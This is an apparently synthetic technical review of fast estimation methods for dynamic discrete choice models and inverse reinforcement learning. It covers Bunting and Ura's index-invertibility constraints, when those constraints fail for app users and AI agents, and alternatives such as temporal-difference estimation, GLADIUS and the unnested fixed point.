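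Most of the solutions of the decision problem are unnecessary, because the problem depends on the market only through the sum λ + θ·W. A program could solve it for a few hundred values of that sum and interpolate. This uses the same structure as the constraints and could make the unconstrained search much faster. The constrained search would also get faster, so the ratio of the two run times might stay about the same, but saving 15 hours matters more than saving 15 minutes. Su and Judd's comparison had a similar weakness because it used a slow version of the nested algorithm.

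In their 2023 version, Bunting and Ura reported an average speed-up of three times, with eight constraints on 14 parameters. The later speed-ups at 500 markets were 26 and 15 times with the same number of constraints, so the number of constraints alone is a poor guide to the time saved.

### How close the two estimates are

The next table shows the typical (root-mean-square) difference from the target for the nine market weights. Bunting and Ura report these differences multiplied by √n, and dividing by √n puts them on the same scale as the weights.

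| | 100 markets | 500 markets |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Newton steps, either target | 0.24 to 0.41 | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| After 20 steps, fixed grid | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.006 to 0.009 |
| After 20 steps, EM | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.0004 to 0.0007 |

With 100 markets, the errors in the constrained estimates are about as large as the weights themselves. The Newton steps then have to make large corrections, and sometimes they fail. When the target was EM, they sometimes diverged and gave one type a share above 100 per cent of the population. Bunting and Ura then changed the starting weights slightly and tried again. They report this problem only for the smallest sample.

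In most cases the differences shrink faster than 1/√n, as the theorem predicts. But 20 Newton steps should leave almost no gap if they are converging on the same peak as the target. The remaining gap for the fixed grid must have another cause, such as a target search that stopped slightly early or a few data sets in which the two searches found different peaks. A single data set with a difference of 0.06 would produce a typical difference of 0.006, even if the other 99 agreed perfectly.

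These gaps are small compared with the sampling error. Bunting and Ura don't report how far either estimate is from the true weights, but by a rough calculation from the model's choice probabilities, the standard error of each market weight is about 0.15 or more with 500 markets. The smallest true weights are 0.1 in size, so an analyst could get the answer in 35 minutes instead of 15 hours and still not know whether those features attract stores or put them off.

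### Why better markets get more openings

The market features predict their own future, so the constraints hold only because each type's choice probability depends on the features through a single weighted sum. It does so because the features are constant over time. Bunting and Ura attribute this to the deterministic transitions, but determinism alone isn't enough. If population grew by 2 per cent a year and unemployment stayed the same, transitions would still be deterministic, yet two markets with equal sums but different populations today would have different sums next year.

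A higher sum also gives the chain some reason to wait, but a short calculation shows that it always makes opening now more likely. Let x = λ + θ·W, and let V(N) be the value of a market with N stores. The chain opens another store when the shock ε is below the cutoff

T(N) = x − cost(N) + β·V(N+1) − β·V(N)

Let p(N) be the probability of opening a store now, and M(N) the expected discounted number of openings from now on, including this period's.

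1. Raising x slightly adds the same amount to the profit from every opening, so V(N) rises by M(N) per unit of x. The chain may also change its plans, but the old plan was optimal, so small changes to it have no first-order effect on value.
2. The cutoff therefore rises by 1 + β·M(N+1) − β·M(N) per unit of x.
3. By definition, M(N) = p(N)·(1 + β·M(N+1)) + (1 − p(N))·β·M(N). Rearranging this shows that the expression in step 2 equals (1 − β)·M(N)/p(N).
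4. M(N) is at least p(N), because it includes the possible opening now. The cutoff therefore rises by at least 1 − β, which is positive.

Every type opens stores more often when the sum is higher, whatever the costs are, so the average over a fixed mix of types also rises.

The response can be weak, though. When the model is solved for a market with average features and no stores yet, the cutoff rises by only about half a unit per unit of x. The chain opens a store in about 30 per cent of such markets in the first period, compared with 35 per cent if the weighted sum of the features is one standard deviation higher. Matching has to detect differences of this size.

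### What the simulation takes as given

Opening probabilities are difficult to estimate with nine continuous features, because few markets are alike in all of them. Even an average of 200 observations has a standard error of about 3 percentage points when the opening rate is 30 per cent. Yet with 500 markets, the bandwidth admits only pairs whose estimated probabilities differ by less than 0.04 standard deviations, so much of the matching reflects estimation error.

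Bunting and Ura's proof that the matrix estimate is consistent assumes that errors in the choice probabilities shrink faster than the bandwidth. Their bandwidth shrinks roughly as n to the power −2/5, but nearest-neighbour averages over nine features converge far more slowly, so the proof doesn't cover the simulation. This slow convergence probably helps to explain why the constrained estimates start so far from the target, although the constraints still point in roughly the right direction and the Newton steps correct much of the error.

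The simulation also departs from the theory by matching on plain frequencies among markets with the same features and number of stores, rather than on choice probabilities averaged over the original mix of types. Reweighting can't correct these frequencies, because once the chain has opened a store in a market, that market can never return to having none.

Markets with equal sums still have equal frequencies, but markets with different sums might also have equal frequencies. Suppose two equally common types open stores at rates of 98 and 2 per cent, and a better location raises these to 99.8 and 10 per cent. Among markets that got a first store in the first period, the share that get another in the second falls from 96 to 92 per cent, because more of them are of the type that rarely opens stores. The simulated types are much closer together, and their share rises from about 27 to 31 per cent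 when the sum rises by one standard deviation, so the shortcut probably does little harm here.

Bunting and Ura also gave the estimators information that an analyst would have to find out:

- They set the number of equations to eight instead of inferring it from the eigenvalues.
- The EM estimator has the correct number of types, and the fixed grid runs from −0.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1, so it contains both true types exactly.
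- The discount factor, the shock distribution and the transition index are all known.

The most important choice in setting the constraints is the number of equations. Too many exclude the true weights from the search, and the Newton steps may then start too far away to recover, while too few make the search slower than it could be. This choice would be harder with real market features, because total population and the numbers of young people and pensioners tend to rise and fall together. Matched markets therefore differ little in some directions, and the eigenvalues for those directions are hard to tell from noise.

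Real studies may also have fewer features. Bunting and Ura list three that Toivanen and Waterson used and three more from a later study. Six features would give five constraints instead of eight. If each of those features also changed over time in its own persistent way, there would be no constraints.

The method does not seem to have a published application to real data yet. In 2023, Bunting and Ura described their exercise as "estimating a dynamic model of the U.K. fast food market", but they used simulated data, and the abstract of their 2025 revision mentions only simulations. Chou, Ridder and Shi (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Nonstationary Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, cite the method among ways to speed up estimation, but their simulations compare a new estimator only with versions of Hotz and Miller's. The British fast-food records would be a natural first test, since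 the analyst would have to choose both the number of equations and the number of types without knowing the answer.

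## Whether the constraints hold when users want different things

No published paper seems to have used the constraints in inverse reinforcement learning. The argument for trying is short:

1. Maximum causal entropy IRL and logit DDC imply the same choice probabilities when the reward, discount factor and transitions are the same. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *Gradients can train reward models*, treat estimating the two kinds of model as a single problem.
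2. Index invertibility is a property of the choice probabilities, features and transitions. It doesn't depend on whether the analyst later fits the reward by maximizing a likelihood, matching feature totals or training a classifier.
3. If an IRL problem meets the assumptions of Bunting and Ura's theorem, its true reward weights therefore satisfy Cθ = 0.

The argument is valid, but five of its assumptions look doubtful for logs of people or AI agents: that all types share the same reward weights, that only a few features predict the next state, that types are independent of the first recorded state, that the reward is linear in continuous features, and that shocks don't depend on the state. The counterexample and repairs that follow are new derivations from the theorem and have not been tested on real logs.

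### Two groups with different tastes

Suppose half of an app's readers care only about fight scenes and the other half only about romance. A chapter's features are its amounts of each, so the reward weights are (1, 0) for fight fans and (0, 1) for romance fans. Nobody looks ahead, and not paying has reward 0. The softmax rule then gives these payment rates:

| Fights, romance | Fight fans | Romance fans | Everyone |
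|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| (0, 2) | 50% | 88% | 69% |
| (0.80, 0.80) | 69% | 69% | 69% |

An analyst who assumes that all readers share the same weights will match all three chapters. The top two rows give 2θ₁ = 2θ₂, and the first and last rows give 1.2θ₁ = 0.8θ₂. Only θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 satisfies both equations, which would mean no reader cares about fights or romance.

With real data, the analyst could easily miss the contradiction. The constraint matrix averaged over the three pairs has eigenvalues of 4.00 and 0.05. Because imperfect matches also produce small eigenvalues, the analyst would probably treat 0.05 as zero. That leaves θ₁ = θ₂, which implies that every reader likes fights and romance equally, though none of them do.

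Bunting and Ura's last few Newton steps are supposed to correct errors in the constraints, but they can fail completely here. Suppose fights and romance have the same distribution across chapters, and the analyst fits two types, each with θ₁ = θ₂. Because the two groups of fans are equally large, swapping the features leaves the population likelihood unchanged. Moving one type's weights slightly towards fights therefore changes the likelihood as much as moving them towards romance, so the slope in that direction is zero. The other slopes are zero too, because the constrained search has already found the best point that satisfies the constraint. Newton's method stops wherever all the slopes are zero, even if the likelihood is higher elsewhere. In a real log the symmetry would only be approximate, so the steps would move the estimate a little, but probably not to the right answer.

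An analyst could detect conflicting tastes by estimating the matrix from a quarter of the log, then half, then all of it, accepting only closer matches each time, and checking whether the small eigenvalues keep falling. Eigenvalues that come from imperfect matching will shrink towards zero under this test, but those that come from conflicting tastes will not.

### Which differences between types matter

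The theorem assumes identical weights, but its proof requires only that, at a fixed transition index, a higher common index makes each type more likely to choose the action. Bunting and Ura note that other models may also have index invertibility.

Types can therefore differ in patience. A patient reader and an impatient one value the future differently, but each values it the same in any two states with the same transition index. Readers can also have wrong beliefs about the future, as long as those beliefs depend only on the transition index.

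Differences in temperature don't break the constraints either. A reader with σ = 2 responds half as strongly to a better chapter as one with σ = 1, but in the same direction. In terms of Zhu and colleagues' mixture of reward directions and temperatures, the constraints hold for one direction with any number of temperatures. They generally fail with two or more directions, and the storks had four.

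If types disagree about only a few features, the analyst can hold those features fixed. Bunting and Ura's model already allows this, since the hidden type can change the effect of any feature that has the same value in both matched states. Suppose there are two types, two actions and 12 continuous features, none of which predicts the next state. If the types disagree about three features, the model has 15 unknown weights: nine common ones and three for each type. Matching states with the same values of the three disputed features gives eight equations for the common weights, leaving seven unknowns.

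The analyst has to know which features the types disagree about. Failing to hold one of these features fixed brings back the false equations, while holding too many features fixed leaves few matching states. If the types disagree about every feature, as the fight and romance fans do, there are no common weights to constrain.

### Separate constraints for each type

Another fix is to estimate each type's choice probabilities first, then build a separate constraint matrix for each type. Users of the same type have the same weights, so the theorem applies again.

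Kasahara and Shimotsu's estimator can do the first step when the log covers each person for long enough. It fits a flexible logit to each type without an economic model of the reward. In their simulations, its choice probabilities were almost as accurate as those from a parametric maximum likelihood estimator. One of their aims was to let economists use methods that start from choice probabilities, such as Hotz and Miller's, on populations with hidden types.

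With nine features and five types there are 45 weights, and eight equations per type would leave only five unknown. The analyst first has to find the types, however, and this mixture likelihood also has several peaks. Each evaluation takes less computation because the analyst doesn't have to solve a decision problem, but the search can still take hours, as it did for the cola data.

The constraints also add little once the analyst has each type's choice probabilities. Under the softmax rule, the difference in a type's log odds between two states with the same transition index equals θ·d, where d is the difference in their features. This holds whether or not the choice probabilities match. The fight fans' log odds of paying are 2, 0 and 0.8 in the three chapters, so a regression on the two features gives weights of exactly (1, 0). Matching choice probabilities would give only the ratio of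 the weights. For the features that predict the next state, the analyst can use the Hotz–Miller method, which needs one set of linear systems and an ordinary logit for each type.

Assigning readers to the wrong group also distorts the constraints. Suppose the analyst counts choices within each assigned group, but a tenth of the supposed fight fans prefer romance. Matching chapters close to (0, 0) then implies that this group values romance 0.11 times as much as fights, and matching close to (2, 0) implies a ratio of 0.26, while the true ratio for fight fans is zero. This error rate is realistic, since econirl's estimator put about a tenth of simulated records in the wrong group.

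Separate constraints are therefore useful mainly to an analyst who doesn't trust the softmax formula, because matching works with other shock distributions too. They also require a limited number of types. Tastes vary continuously in Bunting's model, so every possible taste would have a different constraint matrix.

### States that predict their own future

Each additional weighted sum needed to predict the next state reduces the number of equations. In a chatbot log, every state contains the whole conversation so far, so two different conversations can never lead to the same next state, and the constraint matrix is therefore zero.

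The constraints help almost as little in recommender systems. Suppose a video app summarizes each user's history in 64 numbers and updates them after every video. For each screen, it also draws five continuous features at random, such as a discount and the length of an advert, then discards them. If a user can only watch or skip, matched states give four equations for 69 weights. The analyst learns how users trade off discounts against adverts, which could be useful, but still has to search over 65 unknowns.

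The random features must also have no lasting effects. A video's genre doesn't qualify, because watching the video adds its genre to the history. Even the discount doesn't qualify if users remember it and wait for another. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) discuss the same problem for route choice in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of how people travel. The recorded state should contain everything relevant to the rest of the journey, but it often omits travellers' memories, habitual plans and private information.

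A platform could get more equations by running an experiment in which a randomly chosen group of users sees a sequence of videos fixed in advance. If watching also had no effect on the users themselves, the future would be the same whether they watched or skipped a video, and the analyst could compare any two screens. But someone who has just watched three cookery videos may be tired of them, so the analyst would also have to match users on what they had recently watched. The experiment is even less useful if users can leave for good, because leaving means giving up all the later videos.

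Matching can also work for features that never change, as in the fast-food example. In an app, these might include a user's commuting time or a price plan assigned at sign-up. The analyst then has to show that a higher weighted sum of these features makes the action more likely now, which was always true for store openings but isn't true in general.

Suppose a subscriber can attend a concert tonight only by giving up a pass for the next five. A stronger taste for concerts raises the value of tonight's concert and of each later one. Someone who would have used the pass every time becomes less likely to go tonight, while someone who would hardly have used it becomes more likely to go. In a population with both types, these changes can cancel out in the overall attendance rate, so equal rates no longer imply equal rewards.

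### When users have already sorted themselves

Bunting and Ura weight the records to correct for the way people's choices sort them into different states. For the choice in period t, their formula is

π(a|z) = E[ 1(Aₜ = a) · p(Zₜ) / ( p(Z₁) · p(Z₂|Z₁,A₁) · … · p(Zₜ|Zₜ₋₁,Aₜ₋₁) ) | Zₜ = z ]

Here Z and A are the recorded states and actions, and 1(Aₜ = a) is 1 if the person chose a and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the probability of the first state multiplied by the probability of each later transition, given the person's actions. With discrete states, the formula as written gives probabilities that add up to the number of possible state histories instead of 1, so the analyst also has to divide them by their sum.

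The weights become very uneven in long records because they are products. Suppose every chapter ends either in a cliffhanger or quietly, and the chance of a cliffhanger is again 0.8 after paying and 0.2 after waiting. After ten such steps, a weighted average over 10,000 readers is about as precise as a plain average over 115. After 20 steps, it is about as precise as a plain average over one or two.

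Some of this noise is avoidable. The numerator can be any function of the states the person visited, because the formula only has to cancel the effect of their actions. One good choice gives each step the weight

p(Zₛ|Zₛ₋₁) / p(Zₛ|Zₛ₋₁,Aₛ₋₁)

where the numerator is the transition probability averaged over actions. Epidemiologists call similar ratios stabilized weights. If 90 per cent of chapters end in cliffhangers whatever readers do, the original weights still vary enormously after ten steps, while these all equal one. When actions do have large effects, as in the 80 and 20 per cent example, the noise remains. The analyst should then rely mostly on the first few choices in each record.

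Neither version can correct for sorting that happened before the log began. In the earlier example with equal numbers of payers and waiters, 27 per cent of readers pay when the common reward index is 0. If 80 per cent of the readers first recorded in another state are payers, 27 per cent of readers there pay when the index is about −0.7. Because the same share pays in both states, the analyst would match them and wrongly conclude that their rewards were equal.

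A platform that keeps records from sign-up can also randomize what new users see first. Without randomization, the analyst can match only users whose records begin in the same state, since they have the same mix of types. The transition weights then correct for later sorting by type, and the analyst compares users on differences in the features that the app draws afresh.

Matching users on their first recorded state can't be combined with permanent features. A reader's commuting time is part of that state, so matched readers all have the same commuting time. Without matching, the analyst would have to assume that people with long commutes have the same mix of hidden tastes as everyone else. Bunting and Ura draw market features and hidden types independently in their simulation, but a real town's population and unemployment may well be related to factors the analyst can't observe.

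Estimating each type separately avoids this problem because the analyst no longer averages over types. Kasahara and Shimotsu also divide each record's probability by its transition probabilities, so their basic model requires that any state can follow any other.

### Rewards from neural networks

Many IRL methods now use neural networks, which don't need hand-chosen features. Rawat and Rust report that the Google Maps model has 360 million parameters, and Kang and colleagues also drop the assumption that the reward is linear. A network's parameters are not weights in a single index, so the equations Cθ = 0 don't apply. The main exception is a reward of the form h(θ·z), where h is an invertible function such as the exponential. Bunting and Ura note that their method could allow such a reward.

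If two states have the same transition index and choice probabilities, and the other assumptions hold, a neural reward network should give them the same reward. The analyst could add a penalty to the training objective for any difference between the two rewards, but this doesn't shrink the search the way solving one linear equation for a weight does.

The analyst could instead use a linear layer on frozen features. This means taking a network that turns each chapter's text into, say, 512 numbers, stopping its training, and making the reward a weighted sum of those numbers. The constraints would then apply to the 512 weights. The network should be trained to describe text, because the numbers from a network trained to predict payments would reflect the value of later chapters as well as the reward of the current one.

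With this approach, the number of equations is hard to predict. Bunting and Ura's guarantee requires features that can vary independently, and 512 numbers computed from a few underlying qualities can't. Equations may still exist, though. Suppose the features are a chapter's length in thousands of words and the square of its length, and neither predicts the next state. If readers pay equally often for chapters of 2,000 and 4,000 words, then

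2θ₁ + 4θ₂ = 4θ₁ + 16θ₂

so θ₁ = −6θ₂. If readers dislike extremes, their ideal length is 3,000 words. There is only one underlying variable, and the theorem guarantees nothing, but the match still removes one of the two unknowns.

Two practical problems remain. Many text features belong in the transition index because they usually help predict the next chapter of the same story. Some of the 512 numbers will also be nearly redundant, which makes it hard to choose the number of equations, as it is with correlated market features.

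More flexible rewards can also hide mistakes. Tran and colleagues warn that they can absorb the effects of unavailable options, data errors and selection. For example, if an app hides the wait button from some readers, a neural reward may fit their choices by giving waiting a low value. A linear reward with few features is more likely to fit badly, so the analyst can see that there is a problem.

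### Shocks that depend on the state

Maximum causal entropy IRL with a fixed temperature automatically satisfies the assumption about shocks, because every action has a positive probability and the amount of randomness never changes. Real users may not behave this way. Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2019), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, estimate reward weights without assuming a particular shock distribution. They consider it a strong assumption that shocks are independent of the recorded state, but a weak one that shocks can take any value.

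Suppose readers have a temperature of 1 during the day and 2 late at night, when they tap more carelessly. If they don't look ahead, a daytime chapter with a reward index of 1 and a night-time chapter with an index of 2 both have a payment rate of 73 per cent. Matching the chapters by payment rate would wrongly imply that their rewards are equal. Tran and colleagues describe route-choice models that similarly let the amount of randomness vary between road links.

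The analyst can often fix this by comparing night with night and day with day. The proof still works if the temperature depends only on features that are the same in both matched states, but not if the feature of interest affects the temperature. For example, if a large discount makes readers pay closer attention, holding the discount constant would remove the comparison needed to estimate its value.

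The assumption that every action is possible may be more of a problem with AI agents. Operators often configure language models to discard unlikely tokens, which gives some actions a probability of exactly zero. An agent may never buy at either of two prices even though it considers one much worse, so the analyst should not match states where the probability is zero. If the agent always picks its most likely answer, every probability is 0 or 1, and the analyst can learn how it trades off features only from the states where it switches from one action to the other.

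### Experiments with AI agents

In some ways, ordinary logs of AI agents are more promising than logs of people, because copies of the same model may weigh quality and delivery time the same way even if their owners set different budgets. If the owners' instructions change only the general willingness to buy, the agents still have common weights, and the constraints can hold. An instruction to prefer local suppliers, however, would add a disputed feature. Companies may also assign their agents to different kinds of purchases, so the hidden instructions could be related to the starting states.

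Someone who can run the agents has much more control. To learn how a purchasing agent values 12 features of an offer, an experimenter could:

- keep the model and its instructions the same, so that there is only one type
- randomize the initial budget and other starting conditions
- reset the agent's memory before each query, and draw each offer at random
- tell the agent that its answer will not affect any later offer.

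The last instruction matters because choices depend on what the agent expects, which may differ from the experiment's rules. For example, an agent might save its budget for purchases that will never come. The experimenter can test for this by repeating some offers with an explicit statement that this is the final purchase, and comparing the answers.

If the agent accepts an offer 69 per cent of the time, 1,000 repeated queries estimate the log odds with a standard error of about 0.07. If a model answers immediately with a single token, the experimenter may be able to read the probabilities of "accept" and "reject" directly. If the reward is linear and the offers don't affect the future, 13 suitably chosen offers then determine all 12 weights and a constant.

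Further queries can test these assumptions. For example, if an extra day's delay lowers the log odds by 0.5 for a cheap product and by 2 for an expensive one, either the reward isn't linear in those features or the temperature varies with price. The experimenter can add an interaction between price and delay, but would need more evidence to tell which explanation is right.

Reading one token's probability doesn't work for an agent that reasons before it answers. By the time it reaches "accept", that token may have a probability close to 1, however likely a fresh run is to reach the same conclusion. The reasoning acts as the shock, so the experimenter has to repeat the whole run. An offer with complicated trade-offs may also produce more varied reasoning than a simple one, in which case the shocks would depend on the state.

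An experimenter with this much control can satisfy most of the theorem's assumptions but hardly needs the constraints, because a regression on the log odds also gives the scale of the weights. The constraints would be more useful for a log of many agents that nobody can rerun, if the agents share the same weights and differ mainly in their general willingness to buy.

The table compares the settings. Its entries are judgements based on how such logs usually arise, except for the simulated stores, whose assumptions are known.

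| Setting | Common weights | Few features predict the next state | Types independent of starting state | Linear reward, continuous features | Shocks independent of state, every action possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated store openings | Yes | No, but permanent features work through one sum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading app | Only for features on which payers and waiters agree | Only for prices or other features drawn afresh | Plausible if records start at sign-up | No, the recorded states are discrete | Doubtful |
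| Video recommendations | Unlikely | No, except for randomized features | Plausible if records start at sign-up | Possible with frozen features | Doubtful |
| Conversations with a chatbot | Unlikely | No | Unlikely | Possible with frozen features, but no matches | Doubtful |
| Many companies' AI agents | Plausible for copies of one model with similar instructions | Depends on what the agents remember | Unlikely | Unknown | Depends on sampling settings |
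| Controlled tests of one AI agent | Yes | Yes, by design | Yes, by design | Testable | Partly controllable |

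## Other ways to lower the cost of reward inference

Bunting and Ura's constraints mainly reduce the number of rewards an analyst has to try. Most other recent methods shorten each trial by computing the long-run value of a choice faster, and a few are meant to extract more information from the same log.

### Learning values from logged transitions

Computing the discounted feature totals in Hotz and Miller's method usually requires a model of the transitions and solving a linear system with one unknown per state. In *Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models*, Adusumilli and Eckardt avoid both with a technique from reinforcement learning.

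Let F(s,a) be the discounted total of a feature f for someone who starts with action a in state s. If the log shows state s′ and action a′ next, then F(s,a) should on average equal f(s,a) + β·F(s′,a′). The gap between them is the temporal-difference error:

f(s,a) + β · F(s′,a′) − F(s,a)

In the faster of Adusumilli and Eckardt's two versions, F is a weighted sum of simple functions of the state and action. The analyst solves one small linear system to find the weights that leave the errors uncorrelated with each function. The logged transitions serve as random draws, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate transition probabilities. In the slower version, a random forest or another machine-learning method predicts f(s,a) + β·F(s′,a′) from the current state and action. The prediction becomes the new F, and the analyst repeats this about 20 times.

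The last step is the same logit as in Hotz and Miller's method, so the reward must still be linear in features. Adusumilli and Eckardt tested both versions on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 3,000 firms observed for two periods. The model has five continuous state variables and seven reward weights between 0.5 and 1.5 in size. The last column below averages over the seven weights.

| Estimator | Seconds per data set | Typical error in a weight |
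|---|---|---|
| Temporal difference, simple functions | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Temporal difference, random forest | 44.7 | 0.10 |
| Hotz–Miller on a coarse grid | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The grid divides market conditions into only 16 cells, which makes it a weak baseline, but even this coarse grid, which splits every variable at its median, left some cells empty.

The choice of simple functions can matter more than Adusumilli and Eckardt suggest. They simulated five firms competing in each of 1,000 markets, where the true effect of rivals was 1. The average estimate of that effect was 0.90 with second-order polynomials, 0.69 with third-order ones and 0.51 with fourth-order ones. Their cross-validation procedure picked the second-order version, so an analyst who used the procedure would have avoided the larger errors. With 3,000 markets, the three average estimates were between 0.82 and 0.96.

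The method allows hidden types if the analyst combines it with expectation-maximization (EM), and each type can have its own transitions and reward. But an app's owner still needs a model of the new transitions to forecast behaviour under new rules.

### Neural networks for values

A grid with ten points for each of nine features has a billion states. A neural network can approximate the value function with far fewer parameters, if the analyst trains it to make the two sides of the soft Bellman equation agree at a sample of states. Yao Luo and Peijun Sang instead approximate the value function with a weighted sum of simple functions. Their likelihood includes a penalty for violating the equation, so one search fits both the reward and the value function.

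The difference between the two sides, known as the Bellman error, can be small even when the values are far off. Rawat and Rust note that raising every value by a constant C changes the Bellman error by only (1 − β)·C. At β = 0.9999, values that are all 100 too high have a Bellman error of just 0.01. This mistake is harmless because choices depend only on differences in value, but an equally small Bellman error could also hide errors in those differences. Rawat and Rust cite a remedy by Nguyen (2025), which subtracts the Bellman error at a reference state from the error at every other state. The network then learns how values differ across states but not their overall level, which gives more accurate choices. With hidden types, each type has its own value function, though one network could cover them all if it took a type's reward weights as inputs.

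These methods still need transition probabilities to average over next states. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, remove that requirement and the assumption of a linear reward. Their method, GLADIUS, trains a network for Q both to fit the logged choices through its softmax and to satisfy the soft Bellman equation for the anchor action, whose reward is known.

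The second objective is hard to measure from a log, because the log records only one of the states that could have followed each action. Suppose an action has reward 0 and leads with equal chance to a state with value 0 or a state with value 2, and β is 0.9. The correct Q is 0.9. The discounted value of the state that followed is either 0 or 1.8, so this Q is off by 0.9 every time, and its average squared error is 0.81 even though it is correct. A network trained to reduce this error would learn to give both next states the same value.

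GLADIUS therefore trains a second network to predict the average value of the next state, which is 1 in the example. The squared errors of those predictions measure how much of the 0.81 comes from chance, which is all of it in this case, and the method subtracts that part. Training alternates between the two networks. After training, the reward of any action is its Q minus β times the second network's prediction, with no further computation.

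Kang and colleagues prove that this training reaches the true Q, apart from sampling error, if the network can represent it. They show that the training objective flattens out only near the best answer, so training doesn't get stuck at a worse answer or need many starting points. The bound on the remaining training error falls with the number of steps to the power −1/4, so halving that error can take 16 times as many steps. The sampling error falls at the usual square-root rate. In simulations of Rust's bus problem, including a version with a very large state space, GLADIUS matched or outperformed existing methods.

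Kang and colleagues classify the random-forest version of temporal-difference estimation as unstable, because methods that keep refitting their own predictions can diverge even with unlimited data. This seems too harsh, since divergence is mainly a danger when the analyst evaluates behaviour that differs from the logged behaviour, as Kang and colleagues also say of the linear version. Adusumilli and Eckardt evaluate the logged choices themselves, and prove that each round multiplies the old error by at most β before adding a new prediction error. These new errors can still build up to as much as 20 times the error of a single round when β = 0.95.

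GLADIUS has a more serious limitation for logs of many users, because it treats every choice in the log as made by the same decision-maker. An analyst could first sort the users into five types and then train a pair of networks for each type, but each pair would learn from only part of the data.

### Removing the linear systems from a nonlinear search

The analyst can solve Hotz and Miller's linear systems in advance only because the reward is linear in features. With a neural reward, the analyst must solve at least one new system for every trial. In *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Oğuz and Bray (2026) found a way to solve all the systems in advance for any form of reward. They call it the unnested fixed point.

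The replacement problem from earlier sections shows the idea. An operator who starts with a new part will, in discounted terms, spend 0.735 more periods with a new part than one who starts with an old part, and 0.735 fewer periods with an old one. Therefore

V(new) − V(old) = 0.735 · ( U(new) − U(old) )

where U is the average one-period payoff under the logged choices, including the shock. If the keep rewards are 3.65 and 1.45, U is 3.61 for a new part and 1.42 for an old one, and the difference in value is 1.61, as before. The number 0.735 depends on the choices and transitions but not on the reward. The analyst can compute it once and then try any reward, including the output of a neural network, without solving the problem again.

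A larger problem needs one set of such numbers for every weighted sum of values that the estimator uses, and a likelihood uses too many of them. Oğuz and Bray therefore replace the likelihood:

1. Estimate the choice and transition probabilities from the log.
2. For every state and every action except a reference action, write the log odds as a difference in reward plus a discounted difference in future value. A problem with 540 states and four actions has 1,620 of these equations.
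3. Combine the equations at random into slightly more weighted sums than the reward has parameters, for example 100 sums for about 90 parameters.
4. Solve one linear system for each sum.
5. Find the reward parameters for which the 100 combined equations come closest to holding.

Only step 5 involves the reward, so additional starting points take little time.

Oğuz and Bray tested the method on a simulated grocery store with about 1.07 million observations, using a small neural network to represent the cost of holding stock. With 540 states and one starting point, the median run took about 32 seconds, compared with six hours for the older methods. With 5,400 states, it took 15 minutes, compared with 115 hours. In all single-start comparisons, the new method was between 435 and 7,575 times as fast as Rust's nested algorithm, and at least 59 times as fast as the quickest competitor that gave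 usable estimates, even though the competitors also used a shortcut from the same paper to speed them up.

The accuracy results need more caution. The best run explained 97 per cent of the variation in the true holding cost, but Oğuz and Bray picked it by comparing its estimates with the true values, which an analyst with a real log can't do. About 85 per cent of the runs had errors at least 50 per cent larger than the best run's with the same settings, and the older methods did only slightly better. Oğuz and Bray calculate that an analyst needs at least 21 starts to be 99 per cent sure of including a good run.

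They then fitted a 54,000-state model to real data on 38 laundry detergents in 67 shops of a Shanghai retailer. Solving the linear systems once took 208 minutes and each start took 1.4 minutes, so 1,000 starts took only 7.7 times as long as one. Of the 1,000 starts, 383 produced almost equally good fits. Their estimates of the cost of a delivery were close together, while their estimates of the cost of holding stock varied more.

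The random mixing loses some precision. A second round with better-chosen weights recovers it, making the estimate as precise in large samples as maximum likelihood with separately estimated transitions.

For hidden types, Oğuz and Bray suggest first sorting people into types by their choices, using EM without an economic model, and then fitting a reward to each type. They didn't test this. The sorting alone can take hours, as it did for Chen and colleagues' cola data, compared with the 15 minutes above.

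### Learning more from the same log

None of this reduces the number of readers needed once the analyst has an efficient estimator. Van der Laan and colleagues work on that problem for questions such as how much reward people would get under a different policy, or after losing one of their options. The answers depend on choice and transition probabilities. The analyst can estimate these with flexible machine-learning methods, but these converge slowly, and their errors carry over into the answers.

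Debiased estimation corrects for this. The analyst works out how much a small error in each estimated probability would change the answer, then uses the observed prediction errors to offset that change. The remaining error is roughly the product of two errors. With 10,000 people, a first-step error of 0.1 would leave an error of about 0.01, which is no larger than ordinary sampling error. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that their corrected estimators have the lowest possible large-sample variance under their assumptions, which include softmax choices, a known discount factor, and choice probabilities that are never close to zero.

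The correction doesn't always help. Adusumilli and Eckardt apply one to their estimator, and in the simulation with 3,000 firms it raised the typical error from 0.11 to 0.12 with simple functions and from 0.10 to 0.12 with random forests. There was little bias to remove, and the correction splits the sample, which adds noise.

van der Laan and colleagues also assume that one softmax policy produced the whole log, so their results don't cover hidden types. Within that setting, index restrictions could reduce the data cost. The lowest possible variance depends on how much the analyst assumes, and a correct assumption can't raise it. Someone who knew that one weighted sum of nine features predicts the next state would have much less to learn about transitions than someone who allowed any relationship. That saving would come from the assumption itself, since the constraint matrix adds no precision.

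### A few coordinates for each user

Personalised reward models reduce the data needed for each person by assuming that people's tastes vary in only a few ways. The reward weights of user i are

θᵢ = uᵢ₁·b₁ + … + uᵢₖ·bₖ

where the vectors b are the same for everyone and the k coordinates u belong to the user. With 10,000 users and 512 features, separate weights for everyone would come to 5.12 million numbers. With six shared vectors there are about 63,000, of which only six are specific to any one user.

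Once the shared vectors are known, we can estimate a new user's coordinates with an ordinary logit that has six unknowns. Suppose the user compares pairs of chatbot replies that differ independently by about one unit in each direction, and most choices are close. Then 100 comparisons are enough to estimate each coordinate with a standard error of about 0.2, but too few to determine 512 separate weights.

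A mixture of types is a stricter version of this model. A mixture of two types needs at most two shared vectors, but it restricts every user to one of two points instead of allowing them anywhere in the plane. Mixtures have an advantage when each person provides very little data, as in the coupon model of Chen and colleagues, where each customer gets only one offer.

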